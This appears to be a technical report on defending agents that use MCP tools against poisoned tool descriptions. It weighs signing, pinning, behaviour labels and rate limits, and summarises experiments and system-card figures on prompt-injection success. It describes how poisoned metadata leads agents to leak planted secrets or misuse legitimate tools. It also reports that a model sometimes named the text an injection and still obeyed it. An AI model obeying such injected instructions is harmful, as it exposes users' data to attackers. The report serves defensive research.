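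Sharif's summary describes the signature as covering the full tool object, but the signing procedure omits the title, the output schema and the behaviour labels. A server could relabel a destructive tool as read-only without changing its hash, and a host that skips confirmation for read-only tools would then run it without confirmation.

MCPS also no longer fits the current version of MCP. Client and server agree to use MCPS during MCP's opening handshake, which the 28 July 2026 revision removed. Sharif's second version of MCPS, dated 21 August, still relies on that handshake.

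In Metere's design, the signed document covers the server as a whole. It states the server's identity and its clearance, meaning the most sensitive class of data it may handle. The host checks the document against pinned keys, each trusted only for certain classes. A separate list on the host names the tools the agent may call on that server.

Metere tested the host with a language model as the attacker. The model produced 27,025 distinct tool names meant to get past the list and 14,378 distinct forged server documents, and the host rejected all of them. This is good evidence that the software compares names and checks signatures correctly, but it was not a hard test of the design, because the attacking model had no signing key and the list accepts only exact matches. The test also did not cover an approved tool whose description later changes. The host would accept the new description because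 the list contains only names, and Metere leaves such changes to a separate monitoring system.

These formats are incompatible. *Tool Signing Specification v1* (2026) adds another, in which the host reads trusted keys from a local policy file and verifies tools offline. Metere argues that a scheme from one vendor protects only that vendor's users, and that only MCP's maintainers can establish a common format.

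### Where MCP stands

MCP has no standard field for a signature or hash in a tool definition. The July 2026 specification lists seven parts of a definition: name, title, description, icons, input schema, output schema and annotations. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), which lists the changes in that revision, includes nothing about signing definitions. Model Context Protocol's *Specification Enhancement Proposals (SEPs)*, an index of 36 accepted or finalised proposals, has none on the subject either. Its newest entry dates from April 2026.

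The status of Metere's proposal is unclear. The paper describes it as not yet submitted to the maintainers, but its acknowledgements cite a companion proposal to MCP, number 2809, which is not in the index of accepted proposals.

A host can pin tool definitions without any change to the standard by storing their hashes and comparing them each time it fetches the tool list. The July revision requires servers to suggest how long a client may reuse a saved list, and the specification's example is five minutes. A host that follows the suggestion would detect a changed description at the next fetch, unless the server notified it sooner.

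The same revision gives signatures another use by letting a server mark its tool list as public, so that shared intermediaries can store the list and pass it on to other clients. TLS, the encryption that protects web traffic, covers each connection separately and does not protect a definition while an intermediary is storing it. The publisher's signature would still reveal any alteration.

In its May 2026 guidance, the NSA recommends signing and verifying MCP messages. It notes that MCP relies on TLS and has no integrity check of its own, and suggests putting signatures in the messages' JSON. It also recommends giving messages an expiry time and protection against replay, in which an attacker sends an old message again. Signing messages would cover tool calls and results as well as tool lists. It would not replace pinning, because a server that changed a tool description would also sign the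 message containing the new one.

### What behaviour labels can and cannot do

MCP has a standard field for four behaviour labels. Each label is true or false, and any that the server omits takes a default value.

| Label | Claim when true | Default | Possible use by a client |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | False | Skip the confirmation dialog |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool's changes may destroy something as well as add to it | True | Show a warning first |
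| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call is safe | False | Retry after a failure |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside parties or systems | True | Check the output for untrusted content |

A tool without labels is treated as potentially harmful by default, so honest developers have a reason to label their harmless tools. But many servers have no labels, and clients vary in how strictly they apply the defaults, according to the maintainers' March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol blog.

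Clients have to distrust the labels by default because the server writes them. A server can label a tool read-only even if the tool deletes the user's files. Basil Hosmer, who took part in the original review, argued that clients should ignore all labels from untrusted servers, even the display title. Signing does not solve this, because it shows who labelled the tool read-only but not whether the label is true.

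Labels are more useful when the client has reason to trust the server, for instance because the same company runs both. The client can then ask for confirmation only before destructive calls, or block open-world tools in a session that has already read private data. The maintainers say that few clients make such distinctions, and that most trust any server that has been installed. No MCP client lets users filter tools by label. According to the maintainers, the closest feature in use is GitHub's read-only mode, which about 17% of users have switched on.

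The maintainers also acknowledge that a label does not make a model better at resisting injected instructions and does not enforce anything. Preventing a tool from sending data out requires network controls or a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what a program can reach.

When the post appeared, five proposals for new labels or related features were open, including one by GitHub and OpenAI on trust and sensitivity. A Model Context Protocol interest group is considering whether tool results should have labels too. If a label identified tools that read untrusted data, the host could require more approvals for the rest of the session after such a tool ran.

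### Which threats signing and pinning address

The table below applies to a host that refuses unsigned definitions, knows the genuine publisher's key, and checks every part of the definition that the model reads or the host acts on. These conditions favour signing and pinning.

| Threat | Does signing alone protect? | Does signing with pinning protect? |
|---|---|---|
| Alteration in transit | Yes | Yes |
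| Impersonation of a publisher | Partly | Partly |
| Change after approval | Only against someone without the key | Yes, if the new review is sound |
| Publisher hostile from the start | No | No |
| Changed code behind an unchanged description | No | No |
| Hostile tool results | No | No |
| Name collisions | Partly | Partly |
| Stolen key | No | Partly |

Someone who changes a tool definition in transit cannot produce a valid signature for the new text without the publisher's private key. They could still substitute an older definition that the publisher signed. Pinning reveals that substitution if the user has approved a newer version.

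**Impersonation.** An impostor cannot sign a new description in the publisher's name, but can copy a signed definition unchanged, since it is usually public, and run different code behind it. The person behind the malicious postmark-mcp package copied the real server's code and could have copied a signed definition as well. Sharif's design addresses this by including the author's address, which the client should compare with the address of the server offering the tool. However, the address is optional, and a program installed on the user's own machine has no web address to compare. Pinning adds no protection at the first connection, because the host has no earlier version on record.

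A publisher who turns hostile after a user has approved a tool can sign a changed description, and a host that checks only the signature will accept it. If the host has also pinned a hash of the approved description, the new one won't match, and the host will refuse the tool or ask the user to approve it again. If it asks, the pin protects the user only if they read the new description before approving it.

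Signing and pinning don't protect users from a publisher who is hostile from the start. If the publisher signs a poisoned description and the user approves it, the host's checks will pass as long as the description stays the same. Sharif warns developers not to treat a valid signature as evidence that a tool is safe. Finding harmful instructions in a description requires checking its content. Once they are found, the signature can help identify the publisher, whose other tools can then be blocked.

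The hash covers only the tool's definition, so a developer can change the code behind it without changing the hash, as happened with postmark-mcp. For software on the user's own machine, the host could also pin a hash of the installed package. It cannot do this for a remote server because it never receives the server's code.

**Hostile tool results.** A stranger's email can reach the agent through a mail tool whose definition is genuine and unchanged. If the server also signed its messages, as the NSA recommends, the signature would confirm that the mail server sent the text but would show nothing about the stranger who wrote it.

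**Name collisions.** Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), tool names should be unique within a server, but two servers can each offer a tool called `search`. The NSA warns that a host may then run the wrong one. Signatures can show that the two tools have different publishers, and pins stored by server address keep their records separate. But the model outputs only a name, so the host still has to work out which tool to run. The MCP specification recommends prefixing each name with a server identifier. It advises against using the server's self-reported name as that identifier, because another server may use the same one.

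Someone who steals a publisher's signing key can sign anything as that publisher until hosts receive notice that the key is no longer valid. Pinning limits the damage for existing users, because their hosts will detect a change to any tool they have approved. Those users may still approve the thief's version, because it looks like an ordinary update from a publisher they trust. Pinning doesn't protect new users, or existing users who add a new tool, because their hosts have no earlier version to compare it with.

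### Adoption and the cost of updates

No one seems to have published a count of signed tool definitions or Agent Cards. In July 2026, Lumar's *A2A agent card* classed Agent Cards, signed or unsigned, as "early pilots". Microsoft, Amazon and Google support the cards in their agent platforms, but Lumar could not verify any identified publisher of one on the open web.

Metere reports that public MCP servers do not publish attestation documents because there is no standard to follow. Enclawed therefore connects to Google's Gmail server through a bridge, a local component that lists the permitted tools and that Enclawed itself signs. A host that required signatures from servers would probably have to refuse almost every public one. Pinning is easier to adopt because it needs no cooperation from publishers.

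The main drawback of pinning is that it also flags legitimate updates. A hash changes just as completely when a publisher corrects a spelling mistake as when an attacker adds an instruction. A user with 50 tools whose descriptions each change twice a year would receive 100 approval requests a year, about two a week, and might never see a malicious one. These numbers are illustrative, as there appear to be no published measurements of how often descriptions change or how carefully people read such requests. MCP's maintainers report that developers of autonomous agents already regard confirmations as friction and prefer sandboxing. If an agent runs overnight with nobody available to approve changes, and its host rejects changed tools, a harmless update can stop its work until morning.

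A host can reduce the number of requests by automatically accepting updates signed with the same key as before. This removes the protection that pinning added, because a publisher who turns hostile, or someone who steals the key, can then change an approved tool without review. A company can instead have one person review each update and distribute the new hash to every employee's host. One review then replaces hundreds, and the reviewer is likely to be more careful than someone in the middle of another task. However, this delays every update, including security fixes. Hosts can also highlight changed words to make the review quicker, but the reviewer still has to judge how a model will respond to them.

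## What rate limits can bound and what they cannot stop

Unlike a review of a changed tool description, a rate limit does not depend on anyone judging how a model will respond to the text. It therefore also applies to attacks nobody has recognised and to hostile tool results, which signing and pinning do not cover. But a rate limit counts harmful and harmless events alike, so it cannot stop an attack that needs only one event without also stopping the agent from working.

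### What a limit counts

A model provider may limit how much text an account can send per minute, and an MCP server may limit calls to its tools. These limits protect the operator's computers and budget and stop one customer from crowding out the others. They do little to protect a user whose agent reads a poisoned tool description, because the description arrives in the reply to a single `tools/list` request.

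MCP requires servers to limit the rate of tool calls, but whoever runs the server sets the limit and decides whose calls to count together. The July 2026 revision did not change this rule, judging by Model Context Protocol's list of changes.

A host can also cap its own agent's tool calls. This protects the user from an agent that repeats an action many times, whether because an attacker has misled it or because it is stuck in a loop. The cap can differ by tool, so that a mail agent may read 200 messages an hour but delete only five. A company can enforce such caps for all its staff at a gateway, a program through which its MCP traffic passes. Under the release candidate for MCP's July revision, requests sent over HTTP must name the operation and the tool in their headers (Model Context Protocol, 2026), so a rate limiter can tell a read from a deletion without opening the message. Servers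 must reject a request whose headers and body don't match, which prevents a client from labelling a deletion as a read to get the looser limit.

Limits on the number of outgoing messages, recipients or bytes address data theft most directly, but only if they cover every route out of the system. A cap on emails does not limit web requests that carry the same data. A cap on tool calls also does not reveal a leak that happens during normal work, as when the postmark-mcp package stole emails without any extra calls from its users' agents.

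Finally, a host can limit how many approval prompts it shows a person. Someone who gets fifty in an hour will probably stop reading them. Once the agent reaches the limit, the host has to pause it. If the host started approving actions automatically instead, an attacker could avoid review by triggering a flood of prompts. Under the July revision, a server may ask the user a question only while handling a request from the client. Earlier versions recommended this but did not require it. The rule restricts when a server may ask but not how often, so the host still needs its own limit.

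### Repeated attempts

Suppose that each attempt at an attack succeeds with probability p. Each attempt then fails with probability 1 − p, and if the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each injection attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1% for one attempt, 9.6% for 10 and 63.4% for 100. It first exceeds 50% at the 69th attempt.

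A rate limit slows the growth of k but does not cap it. If a limit allows ten attempts an hour, an attacker needs ten hours to make 100, and the chance of success by then is still 63.4%. The delay helps only if someone notices the attack in the meantime. A fixed total that a person has to renew does cap k, but the agent stops working when it reaches that total.

Real attempts are often not independent, partly because targets differ. If one of ten mail assistants obeys a hostile email 10% of the time and the other nine never do, the average success rate is 1%, and the formula predicts a 63.4% chance of at least one success after 100 attempts on a randomly chosen assistant. The true chance is about 10%, which is the chance of picking the weak assistant, because that assistant will almost certainly obey at least once in 100 attempts. Such differences between targets can only make the true chance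 lower than the formula predicts.

An attacker who learns from each failure can succeed more often than predicted, because later attempts are then more likely to work than the first. Blocking a sender after the host detects a few suspicious messages has the opposite effect.

A rate limit on a single agent also works only if the attacker's attempts fall on that agent. A web page can reach thousands of agents, each of which reads it once and stays well within its own limit. In its September 2026 system card for the model Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic notes that an attacker can likewise send one email to a thousand inboxes without choosing a particular victim. If an agent read each inbox and had a 0.1% chance of obeying, the attacker would average one success, and the chance of at least one would be 63.2% if the outcomes were independent. Agents that run the same model tend to fail on the same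 text, so the real outcome is more likely to be either no victims or many. A mail provider could limit how many inboxes one sender reaches, but there is no comparable place to limit how many agents read a public web page.

### Measured success by number of attempts

No one seems to have published an experiment that runs the same injection attacks with and without a rate limit. The closest evidence is in system cards, where developers report safety tests of a new model. Some give the attack success rate for different numbers of attempts, which indicates what a cap on attempts might achieve.

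The Fable 5.1 card includes several such tests. One is a benchmark from Gray Swan, a company that runs public competitions in attacking AI models. Gray Swan selected 1,804 attacks that had worked across several models and applied them in 37 scenarios involving coding, tool use and control of a computer screen. The Claude models had their standard filters for dangerous requests but no safeguards specific to prompt injection. The attack success rate against Fable 5.1 was 0.1% after one attempt, 0.7% after ten and 1.0% after fifteen.

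Other tests used Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, which made 200 attempts per scenario. Anthropic ran these tests with and without its "probes", which inspect tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them. In a browser test, the attacker had ten attempts in each of 110 environments.

Results for two older models show the effect of more attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's figures for Opus 4.5 at up to 100 attempts, and VentureBeat gives Anthropic's February 2026 figures for Opus 4.6 controlling a screen. The table compares the measured rates with those the formula predicts from the single-attempt rate. In the 200-attempt tests and the browser test, the measured rate is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

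| Model and test | Success per attempt | Attempts | Measured | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99.2% |
| Opus 4.6, screen control, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | Over 99.9% |
| Fable 5, later version of the benchmark | 0.6% | 15 | 6.5% | 8.6% |
| Opus 5, later version of the benchmark | 0.4% | 15 | 4.8% | 5.8% |
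| Fable 5.1, later version of the benchmark | 0.07% | 15 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Fable 5.1, screen control, no probes | 0.07% | 200 | 14.3% | 13.3% |
| Fable 5.1, browser, no probes | 2.64% | 10 | 9.1% | 23.5% |
| Fable 5.1, coding, no probes | 9.26% | 200 | 77.5% | Over 99.9% |
| Fable 5.1, coding, with probes | 2.05% | 200 | 45% | 98.4% |
| Fable 5.1, coding, stronger attacker, no probes | 56.87% | 200 | 95% | Over 99.9% |
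| Fable 5.1, coding, stronger attacker, with probes | 12.80% | 200 | 90% | Over 99.9% |

The measured rates rise with the number of attempts, but usually more slowly than the formula predicts. The gap is clearest for Opus 4.5, which had a single-attempt rate of nearly 5% but a rate of 63% after 100 attempts, almost what the formula gives for p = 1%. This is probably because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. The 78.6% rate for Opus 4.6 equals 11 out of 14, and Anthropic's later screen-control test has 14 scenarios. If the earlier test also had 14, three scenarios withstood all 200 attempts.

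In the two rows where the formula fits well, the attacker hardly ever succeeded. The benchmark row's 0.07%, which Anthropic rounds to 0.1%, comes from five successes in 7,124 trials, and the screen-control test had two successes in 2,800. At such low rates, the formula and the measured curve are both almost straight lines, so their agreement is weak evidence that the attempts were independent.

The coding results mostly describe an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, because Anthropic's filter for cybersecurity requests diverts what it flags to that model. In the test with the stronger attacker and no probes, the filter diverted about 64% of requests. All the successful attacks came through Opus 4.8, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. A user of the product would still face the combined attack success rate of the two models.

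In that test the probes cut the share of attempts that succeeded from 56.87% to 12.80%, but the number of scenarios with at least one success fell only from 38 to 36 out of 40. An attacker with 200 tries can fail most of them and still succeed. A cap on attempts would therefore make the probes more useful, though the card does not give the coding results for smaller numbers of attempts. The cap would matter most in scenarios where an attack works only occasionally. If an attack works half the time, an attacker limited to five attempts would still have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once.

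Anthropic calls the Shade tests deliberately permissive, because real attackers usually do not know the target system in detail and risk detection when they try repeatedly. That is a fair argument for limiting attempts, but an attacker can practise elsewhere, where the victim's limit does not apply. The card's browser test is evidence that this works. Red-teamers, people who attack a system to test it, first developed the attacks against the older Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic then applied them to Fable 5.1, where 2.64% of attempts succeeded without the extra safeguards.

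With Anthropic's strongest safeguards on, none of the 1,100 browser attempts succeeded. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.27%, at 95% confidence. Ten attempts in the same environment are unlikely to be independent, so the rate could be somewhat higher. Even at 0.27%, a page that reached 10,000 agents would succeed about 27 times.

Anthropic has since released Claude Opus 5.5, whose *System Card* (2026) describes it as similar to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test reported.

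OpenAI's published rates are averages per attempt. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that in August 2026 indirect attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 3.77% of the time and direct attacks about 0.05% of the time. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) says that in October OpenAI reported 97.13% robustness to indirect injection for the newer GPT-6 Sol. At the resulting success rate of 2.87% per attempt, the formula predicts a 25% chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. Given how far the formula overshot in Anthropic's tests, the real figure is probably lower against an attacker who does not adapt.

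VentureBeat's February comparison found no results from OpenAI or Google broken down by number of attempts for their models at the time. Anthropic's September card includes a Google model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, with a 9.2% attack success rate after fifteen attempts. This was the lowest rate among models from companies other than Anthropic, most of which were between 24% and 53%. Anthropic understands that Gray Swan tested those models through their public interfaces, which may have had extra safeguards.

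### A worked example of bounded damage

A limit can also reduce the harm after an attack has succeeded. For example, if a host lets its agent send at most ten messages in any sixty seconds, and someone stops a hijacked agent after thirty minutes, the agent can send at most 300 messages in that time. These numbers are illustrative.

The bound is the limit multiplied by the time to detection, so halving either one halves the bound. The bound also depends on how the limiter counts. A limiter that resets at the start of each clock minute could let 310 messages through, because a thirty-minute period can overlap thirty-one clock minutes.

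This bound is useful against some kinds of harm. An agent that sends spam to a customer list does roughly a tenth as much damage with 300 messages as with 3,000. The bound is less useful against the theft of secrets, because most of the loss can come from the first message. A password fits in a few dozen characters, and a single email can carry a whole folder as an attachment. A size limit helps with the folder. At 10 kilobytes per message, the 300 messages could carry about 3 megabytes, which is too little for most mail archives but enough for many passwords.

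Low-volume theft may also go unnoticed for longer. The host has an obvious reason to alert someone when an agent suddenly reaches its sending limit, but not when it sends one extra message on a busy day. In Microsoft's example of the poisoned finance tool, the leak would have counted as one legitimate request under a call limit.

### What a server can tie a limit to after July 2026

A rate limit needs a rule for deciding which requests to count together. Before the July 2026 revision of MCP, a server could issue a client a session identifier, which the client sent with every later request. The server could count requests by session, but sessions never reliably identified anyone. The NSA noted that MCP left it to developers to connect a session to an identity. A server that counted only by session would also give a client a new allowance whenever the client reconnected.

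The July revision removed these sessions so that operators could run a server as several identical copies. Under the old design, the identifier tied each client to the copy that had issued it, unless the copies shared session records. Each request now contains everything a server needs, so any copy can answer it.

The best remaining option is to limit requests per account, identified by the login or access token sent with each request. Many servers have no authentication, so their operators have little except the network address to base a limit on. Addresses don't reliably identify users, since an office of 500 people may share one and a single attacker can use many.

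Clients should also state the name and version of their software in each request. But a client can write anything there, and every user of the same application normally sends the same name. A rate limit based on this information would be easy to avoid and could block thousands of unrelated people.

A server that needs to remember something between calls can create a handle, such as a shopping basket number, which the model passes back as an ordinary input. The server can limit a single task by counting calls per handle. But the handle is text in the model's context, and Kale, an engineer who builds agent systems, warns in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* (2026) that anyone who can read or insert that text can use the handle. Kale recommends checking handles on every request and tying long-running tasks to an identity. Without that check, one user's calls could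 use up another user's allowance.

If three copies of a server each allow an account 60 calls a minute and do not share their counts, the account can make 180. The operator can prevent this by putting the limit in a gateway in front of the copies or by having them share a counter. Both options require a shared record, which MCP itself no longer needs.

None of this affects limits inside the host. The host runs the agent, so it can still match each tool call to its user, conversation and task.

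### Denial of service

Rate limits are most directly useful against denial of service, in which an attacker overloads a system to make it unavailable. The number of requests causes the harm, so a cap reduces it without identifying the attacker. According to the NSA, ways to exhaust an MCP server include floods of prompts, malformed inputs and tasks that create further tasks.

If each task starts two more, ten generations produce 1,023 tasks and twenty produce more than a million. A cap on the number of generations stops this growth earlier than a cap on requests per minute, without slowing ordinary work that stays within two or three generations.

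Limiting the number of requests works poorly when a few of them use a lot of computing resources. The NSA describes attackers who exhaust a server with legitimate but overly complex tasks, and warns that this can be hard to distinguish from a busy period. Operators can also limit the work itself, such as by capping running time, memory and simultaneous tasks. The July revision of the Model Context Protocol allows more complicated parameter schemas, and recommends that programs limit how deeply a schema can nest and how long they spend checking data against it.

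An attacker can also use a rate limit to deny service. If all of a company's agents share one allowance, an injected instruction that makes one agent repeat useless calls can stop the others from working. Separate allowances confine the problem to that agent, though its user still loses access until the limit resets.

### The cost to legitimate agents

Agents often make many calls in a short time. An assistant reading 200 emails one at a time would finish in a few minutes without a limit, but needs twenty minutes at ten calls a minute. The same limit barely slows an attacker who wants the agent to send one message. Tightening a general limit therefore tends to burden busy users before it stops a patient attacker.

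Some features of the July revision make honest clients send more requests. If a server needs the user's confirmation in the middle of a call, the client gets the answer and sends the original call again, so one action counts as two calls. A client whose connection breaks during a reply also has to repeat the request. For long-running tasks, the client sends separate requests to check progress. A limiter can exempt those checks because their headers identify them, but a repeated call has the same headers as a new one.

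If a rate limiter's refusal reaches the model as an error, the model may retry and add to the load. Hosts can avoid this by enforcing the waiting time in ordinary code. An agent that has changed half of a set of records may still leave them inconsistent while it waits, so a long job needs a way to resume safely.

Rate limits disrupt users less when they depend on what an action can do. A host might allow hundreds of reads an hour but only a few deletions, and ask the user before the agent writes to someone new. Most people would rarely notice such limits. However, these limits would not have prevented the leak in Invariant Labs' GitHub demonstration, which took only one pull request.

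## Experiments with poisoned tool descriptions

Experiments can measure how often an agent obeys a poisoned tool description because the researchers choose the attacks and see every outcome, whereas field reports rarely include failed attacks. Published attack success rates range from 0% to 100%, depending on the model, the attacks chosen and what the researchers counted as a success.

### MCPTox

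In *MCPTox*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) ran the first large test of poisoned tool descriptions. They took 353 tools from 45 real MCP servers and built 1,348 test cases, each with an ordinary user request and one poisoned tool. The poisoned description was written to make the agent misuse one of the server's legitimate tools, such as by reading a private file or changing the recipient of an email. They put this description in the system prompt alongside the genuine ones and recorded which tool call the model made.

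The experiments covered 20 model settings, with some models tested both with and without step-by-step reasoning. The average attack success rate was 36.5%, and the highest was 72.8%, for OpenAI's o1-mini. Attacks that altered the inputs to a tool call the user wanted worked best, succeeding 46.7% of the time, perhaps because the agent was still calling the right tool. Models almost never refused, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which refused most often, did so in fewer than 3% of cases.

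MCPTox counts an attack as successful if the model produces the call the attacker wanted. Wang and colleagues did not measure whether these calls would have caused harm, and a host might have blocked some of them. In 18.9% of the failed attacks, the agent called the poisoned tool itself. This behaviour is also risky, but the researchers counted it as a failed attack because the attacks were supposed to work through legitimate tools alone.

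Wang and colleagues concluded that more capable models are often easier to attack because they follow instructions better. Their best evidence comes from the Qwen3 family, where switching on reasoning raised the attack success rate by 22 to 35 percentage points in all four models. The evidence that larger models are easier to attack is weaker. With reasoning on, the rates from the smallest model to the largest were 41.8%, 27.1%, 58.5% and 50.6%.

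### Executing the calls

In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), researchers at the software company Dynatrace, went further and let the agents' tool calls run. In each trial, they connected an agent to a legitimate server with tools for handling files and making web requests, and to a malicious server with poisoned metadata. They planted a secret in a folder the agent could read, then gave the agent a harmless task. A separate server stood in for the attacker's website and logged every request it received, so the researchers could confirm a leak without relying on the agent's own record.

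The plan was to run each of 45 attack scenarios on each of 18 models in 12 frameworks, the libraries that connect a model to its tools, for a total of 9,720 trials. One of the 12 was a baseline, OpenAI's programming interface with no framework. The trials ran in July 2026.

Shaikh and Montaruli report that the attack succeeded in 2,113 of 9,215 scored trials, or 22.9%. This rate excludes 505 of the 9,720 total trials because they produced no verdict. The researchers skipped 268 of these, mostly because four frameworks could not run GPT-5.5, and the other 237 ended in errors. With all 9,720 trials included, the 2,113 successes would be 21.7%. The exclusions make little difference to the rate, which would be 22.4% if every error counted as a failed attack and 24.9% if every error counted as a success.

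The successes differ in how much they prove:

| Strongest evidence in the trial | Trials | Share of successes | Share of scored trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| The secret reached the attacker's server | 255 | 12.1% | 2.8% |
| The agent contacted that server without sending the secret | 487 | 23.0% | 5.3% |
| The agent made a call the attacker wanted, but the server logged no contact | 1,371 | 64.9% | 14.9% |

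The share of attacks that were dangerous could be higher than 2.8%. In 1,067 of the 1,371 trials without logged contact, the agent had called a tool on the malicious server, which recorded the call but forwarded nothing. A real attacker running that server would have received whatever the agent put in the call. If all 1,067 calls had contained the secret, it would have leaked in 14.3% of scored trials, so the real figure for this set of attacks is between 2.8% and 14.3%. In another 290 trials, the agent read the secret file but did not send it anywhere.

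Shaikh and Montaruli checked 1,259 transcripts by hand, and a second full run gave the same verdict in 93.5% of trials. Such checks are worthwhile because a grading program can produce false successes. In *Labels Are Not Endpoints*, Ahmed and Abbas (2026) audited one of their own experiments and found that their grader could record a successful attack only if the tool metadata was poisoned. The same harmless behaviour therefore counted as benign in one trial and as an attack in another. When they regraded the results without that information, 58 supposed attacks or attempted hijacks turned out to be harmless, authorised work, leaving three real transfers of protected data and one case of unauthorised forwarding. Their 10,200 runs also contained only 180 distinct requests, since they had set the models to answer identically each time.

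### Differences between models

The choice of model mattered much more than the choice of framework in Shaikh and Montaruli's experiment. The table shows ten of the 18 models.

| Model | Successful attacks | Scored trials | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2 | 465 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 | 530 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10 | 527 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19 | 534 | 3.6% |
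| GPT-5.5 | 44 | 354 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77 | 530 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 114 | 527 | 21.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 201 | 527 | 38.1% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 233 | 533 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 245 | 493 | 49.7% |

These results do not support a general rule that better models are easier to attack. Anthropic's newer models were much more resistant than its older ones, while Mistral's newer large model was twice as vulnerable as its predecessor. Shaikh and Montaruli think the most likely cause is how much each company invests in safety training. This explanation is plausible, but they could not test it.

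Fable 5's rate excludes trials in which its provider's content filter stopped the request before the model produced any output. No attack succeeded in those trials, so excluding them does not make the model look safer. However, users whose requests were blocked this way would have got no work done.

Recognising an attack did not always stop a model from carrying it out. Opus 4.8 explicitly refused 223 times, citing the poisoned description. But in four of its ten failures, Sonnet 5 described the text as a prompt injection and then made the call the attacker wanted.

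DeepSeek-R1 had one of the highest attack success rates in MCPTox, 70.9%, but one of the lowest in Shaikh and Montaruli's study. The two studies used different attacks and definitions of success, which may explain part of the gap. But R1's rate was also identical in nine of the frameworks Shaikh and Montaruli tested. Since only 19 attacks on R1 succeeded in total, no more than about two of the 45 scenarios worked in each of those nine. One possible explanation is that R1 made few tool calls of any kind in them. Shaikh and Montaruli did not measure how often agents completed their tasks without an attack, so a low rate could mean that an agent resisted the attacks or that it did very little. The same doubt applies to Google's Gemma 3 27B, at 4.1%, which also had an identical rate in all nine frameworks.

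### Why most frameworks performed alike

Nine of the 12 set-ups had success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%. One of these was the baseline with no framework, at 25.3%, so the eight frameworks in this range seem to have provided almost no protection on average.

Shaikh and Montaruli also read the code of the 11 real frameworks. Every one passed tool descriptions from the server to the model without checking their content. None limited a description's length or compared it with an earlier version. Some had features that look like defences but serve another purpose. For example, Agno can ask the user to confirm a call, but it does not inspect the description that prompted it.

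Two frameworks reduced the attack success rate, both by accident. Pydantic AI, where 16.6% of attacks succeeded, does not allow two tools with the same name. In 14 scenarios the malicious tool had the same name as a legitimate tool, so the connection failed before the model read anything, and the researchers scored 250 such trials as resistant. Without those trials, the attack success rate would be 25.0%, about the same as for the other frameworks. An attacker could avoid this protection by choosing a different name.

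AG2 had the lowest rate, 4.6%, and its agents never contacted the attacker's server. AG2's component for running tool calls rarely completed the outgoing request. Shaikh and Montaruli warn against treating AG2 as a secure choice, because the model still produced the malicious call and a different configuration might run it. It is also unclear whether AG2 would have completed legitimate outgoing requests, since there is no measure of ordinary task completion.

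The smolagents framework did worst, at 34.4%. It presents tools to the model as code, and Shaikh and Montaruli suspect that this bypasses safety training based on ordinary tool definitions.

The nine frameworks had similar averages, but results for individual models varied more. For a typical model, the attack success rate varied by about 10 percentage points across the frameworks, and for Llama 4 Maverick by 36.5. Each combination of model and framework had at most 45 trials, so some of this variation is probably due to chance. The researchers' connecting code may also have affected the comparison. For five frameworks, it merged the two servers' tool lists and kept the malicious version whenever two names matched, because the framework would otherwise have failed or dropped one of the tools. Without this code, some of those frameworks might have blocked a few attacks.

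A separate study of agent safety, cited in *Weighing the Envelope* (2026), gives some support to the finding that the model matters more than the framework. In that study, the software around the model explained only 0.5% of the variation in results.

### A simple scanner

Shaikh and Montaruli wrote a scanner to see what a framework could do with little effort. It checks each description when a server first offers it, looking for wording typical of injected instructions, for encoded text, and for lengths over 500 characters. They ran it on the 45 scenarios and on 125 harmless descriptions from ten public servers.

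The scanner rejected 20 of the 45 scenarios and wrongly flagged nine of the harmless descriptions, a false-positive rate of 7.2%. The check for instruction-like wording caught all 20, including two that the length check also caught. The 25 that got through either put their instructions outside the description or used wording the scanner did not recognise.

Six of the nine false alarms came from descriptions that mentioned another tool on the same server, usually to tell the model when to use it instead. Such references are good practice, but many attacks also use them, so stricter rules would probably flag more harmless tools. Even a 7.2% false alarm rate is high for everyday use. If false alarms were independent, a server with 20 harmless tools would have a 78% chance of at least one.

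The scanner's 44% detection rate counts every scenario equally and does not measure how many of the 2,113 successful attacks the scanner would have stopped. The rate was also measured on attacks that nobody had rewritten to evade the scanner. Shaikh and Montaruli recommend the scanner only alongside checks for changed descriptions and hostile tool results.

### Five rejected reports

Before publishing, Shaikh and Montaruli sent five private security reports to four organisations. The organisations rejected all five, saying either that the behaviour was intended or that someone else should deal with it. In the replies that Shaikh and Montaruli quote, no organisation disputed that the attacks work.

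LangChain received two of the reports. It answered the first by saying that its library should pass on information exactly as the server supplied it, and that "this is not the appropriate place for any sort of validation". It closed the second, about inputs that bypassed a format check, on the grounds that the software was working as intended. The first answer is reasonable in that developers would not want a library to rewrite tool descriptions without telling them, but a library can hash a description and warn about a change without altering it.

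The maintainers of MCP's software development kit rejected a report about tools that change after approval. They replied that hosts should protect against this by reviewing tool calls, since a malicious server controls the notification that its tools have changed. They are right that a host should not depend on the notification, but reviewing calls is a weak substitute for pinning if the confirmation dialog hides part of the input, as Cursor's did in Invariant Labs' demonstration, or if nobody is available to review them.

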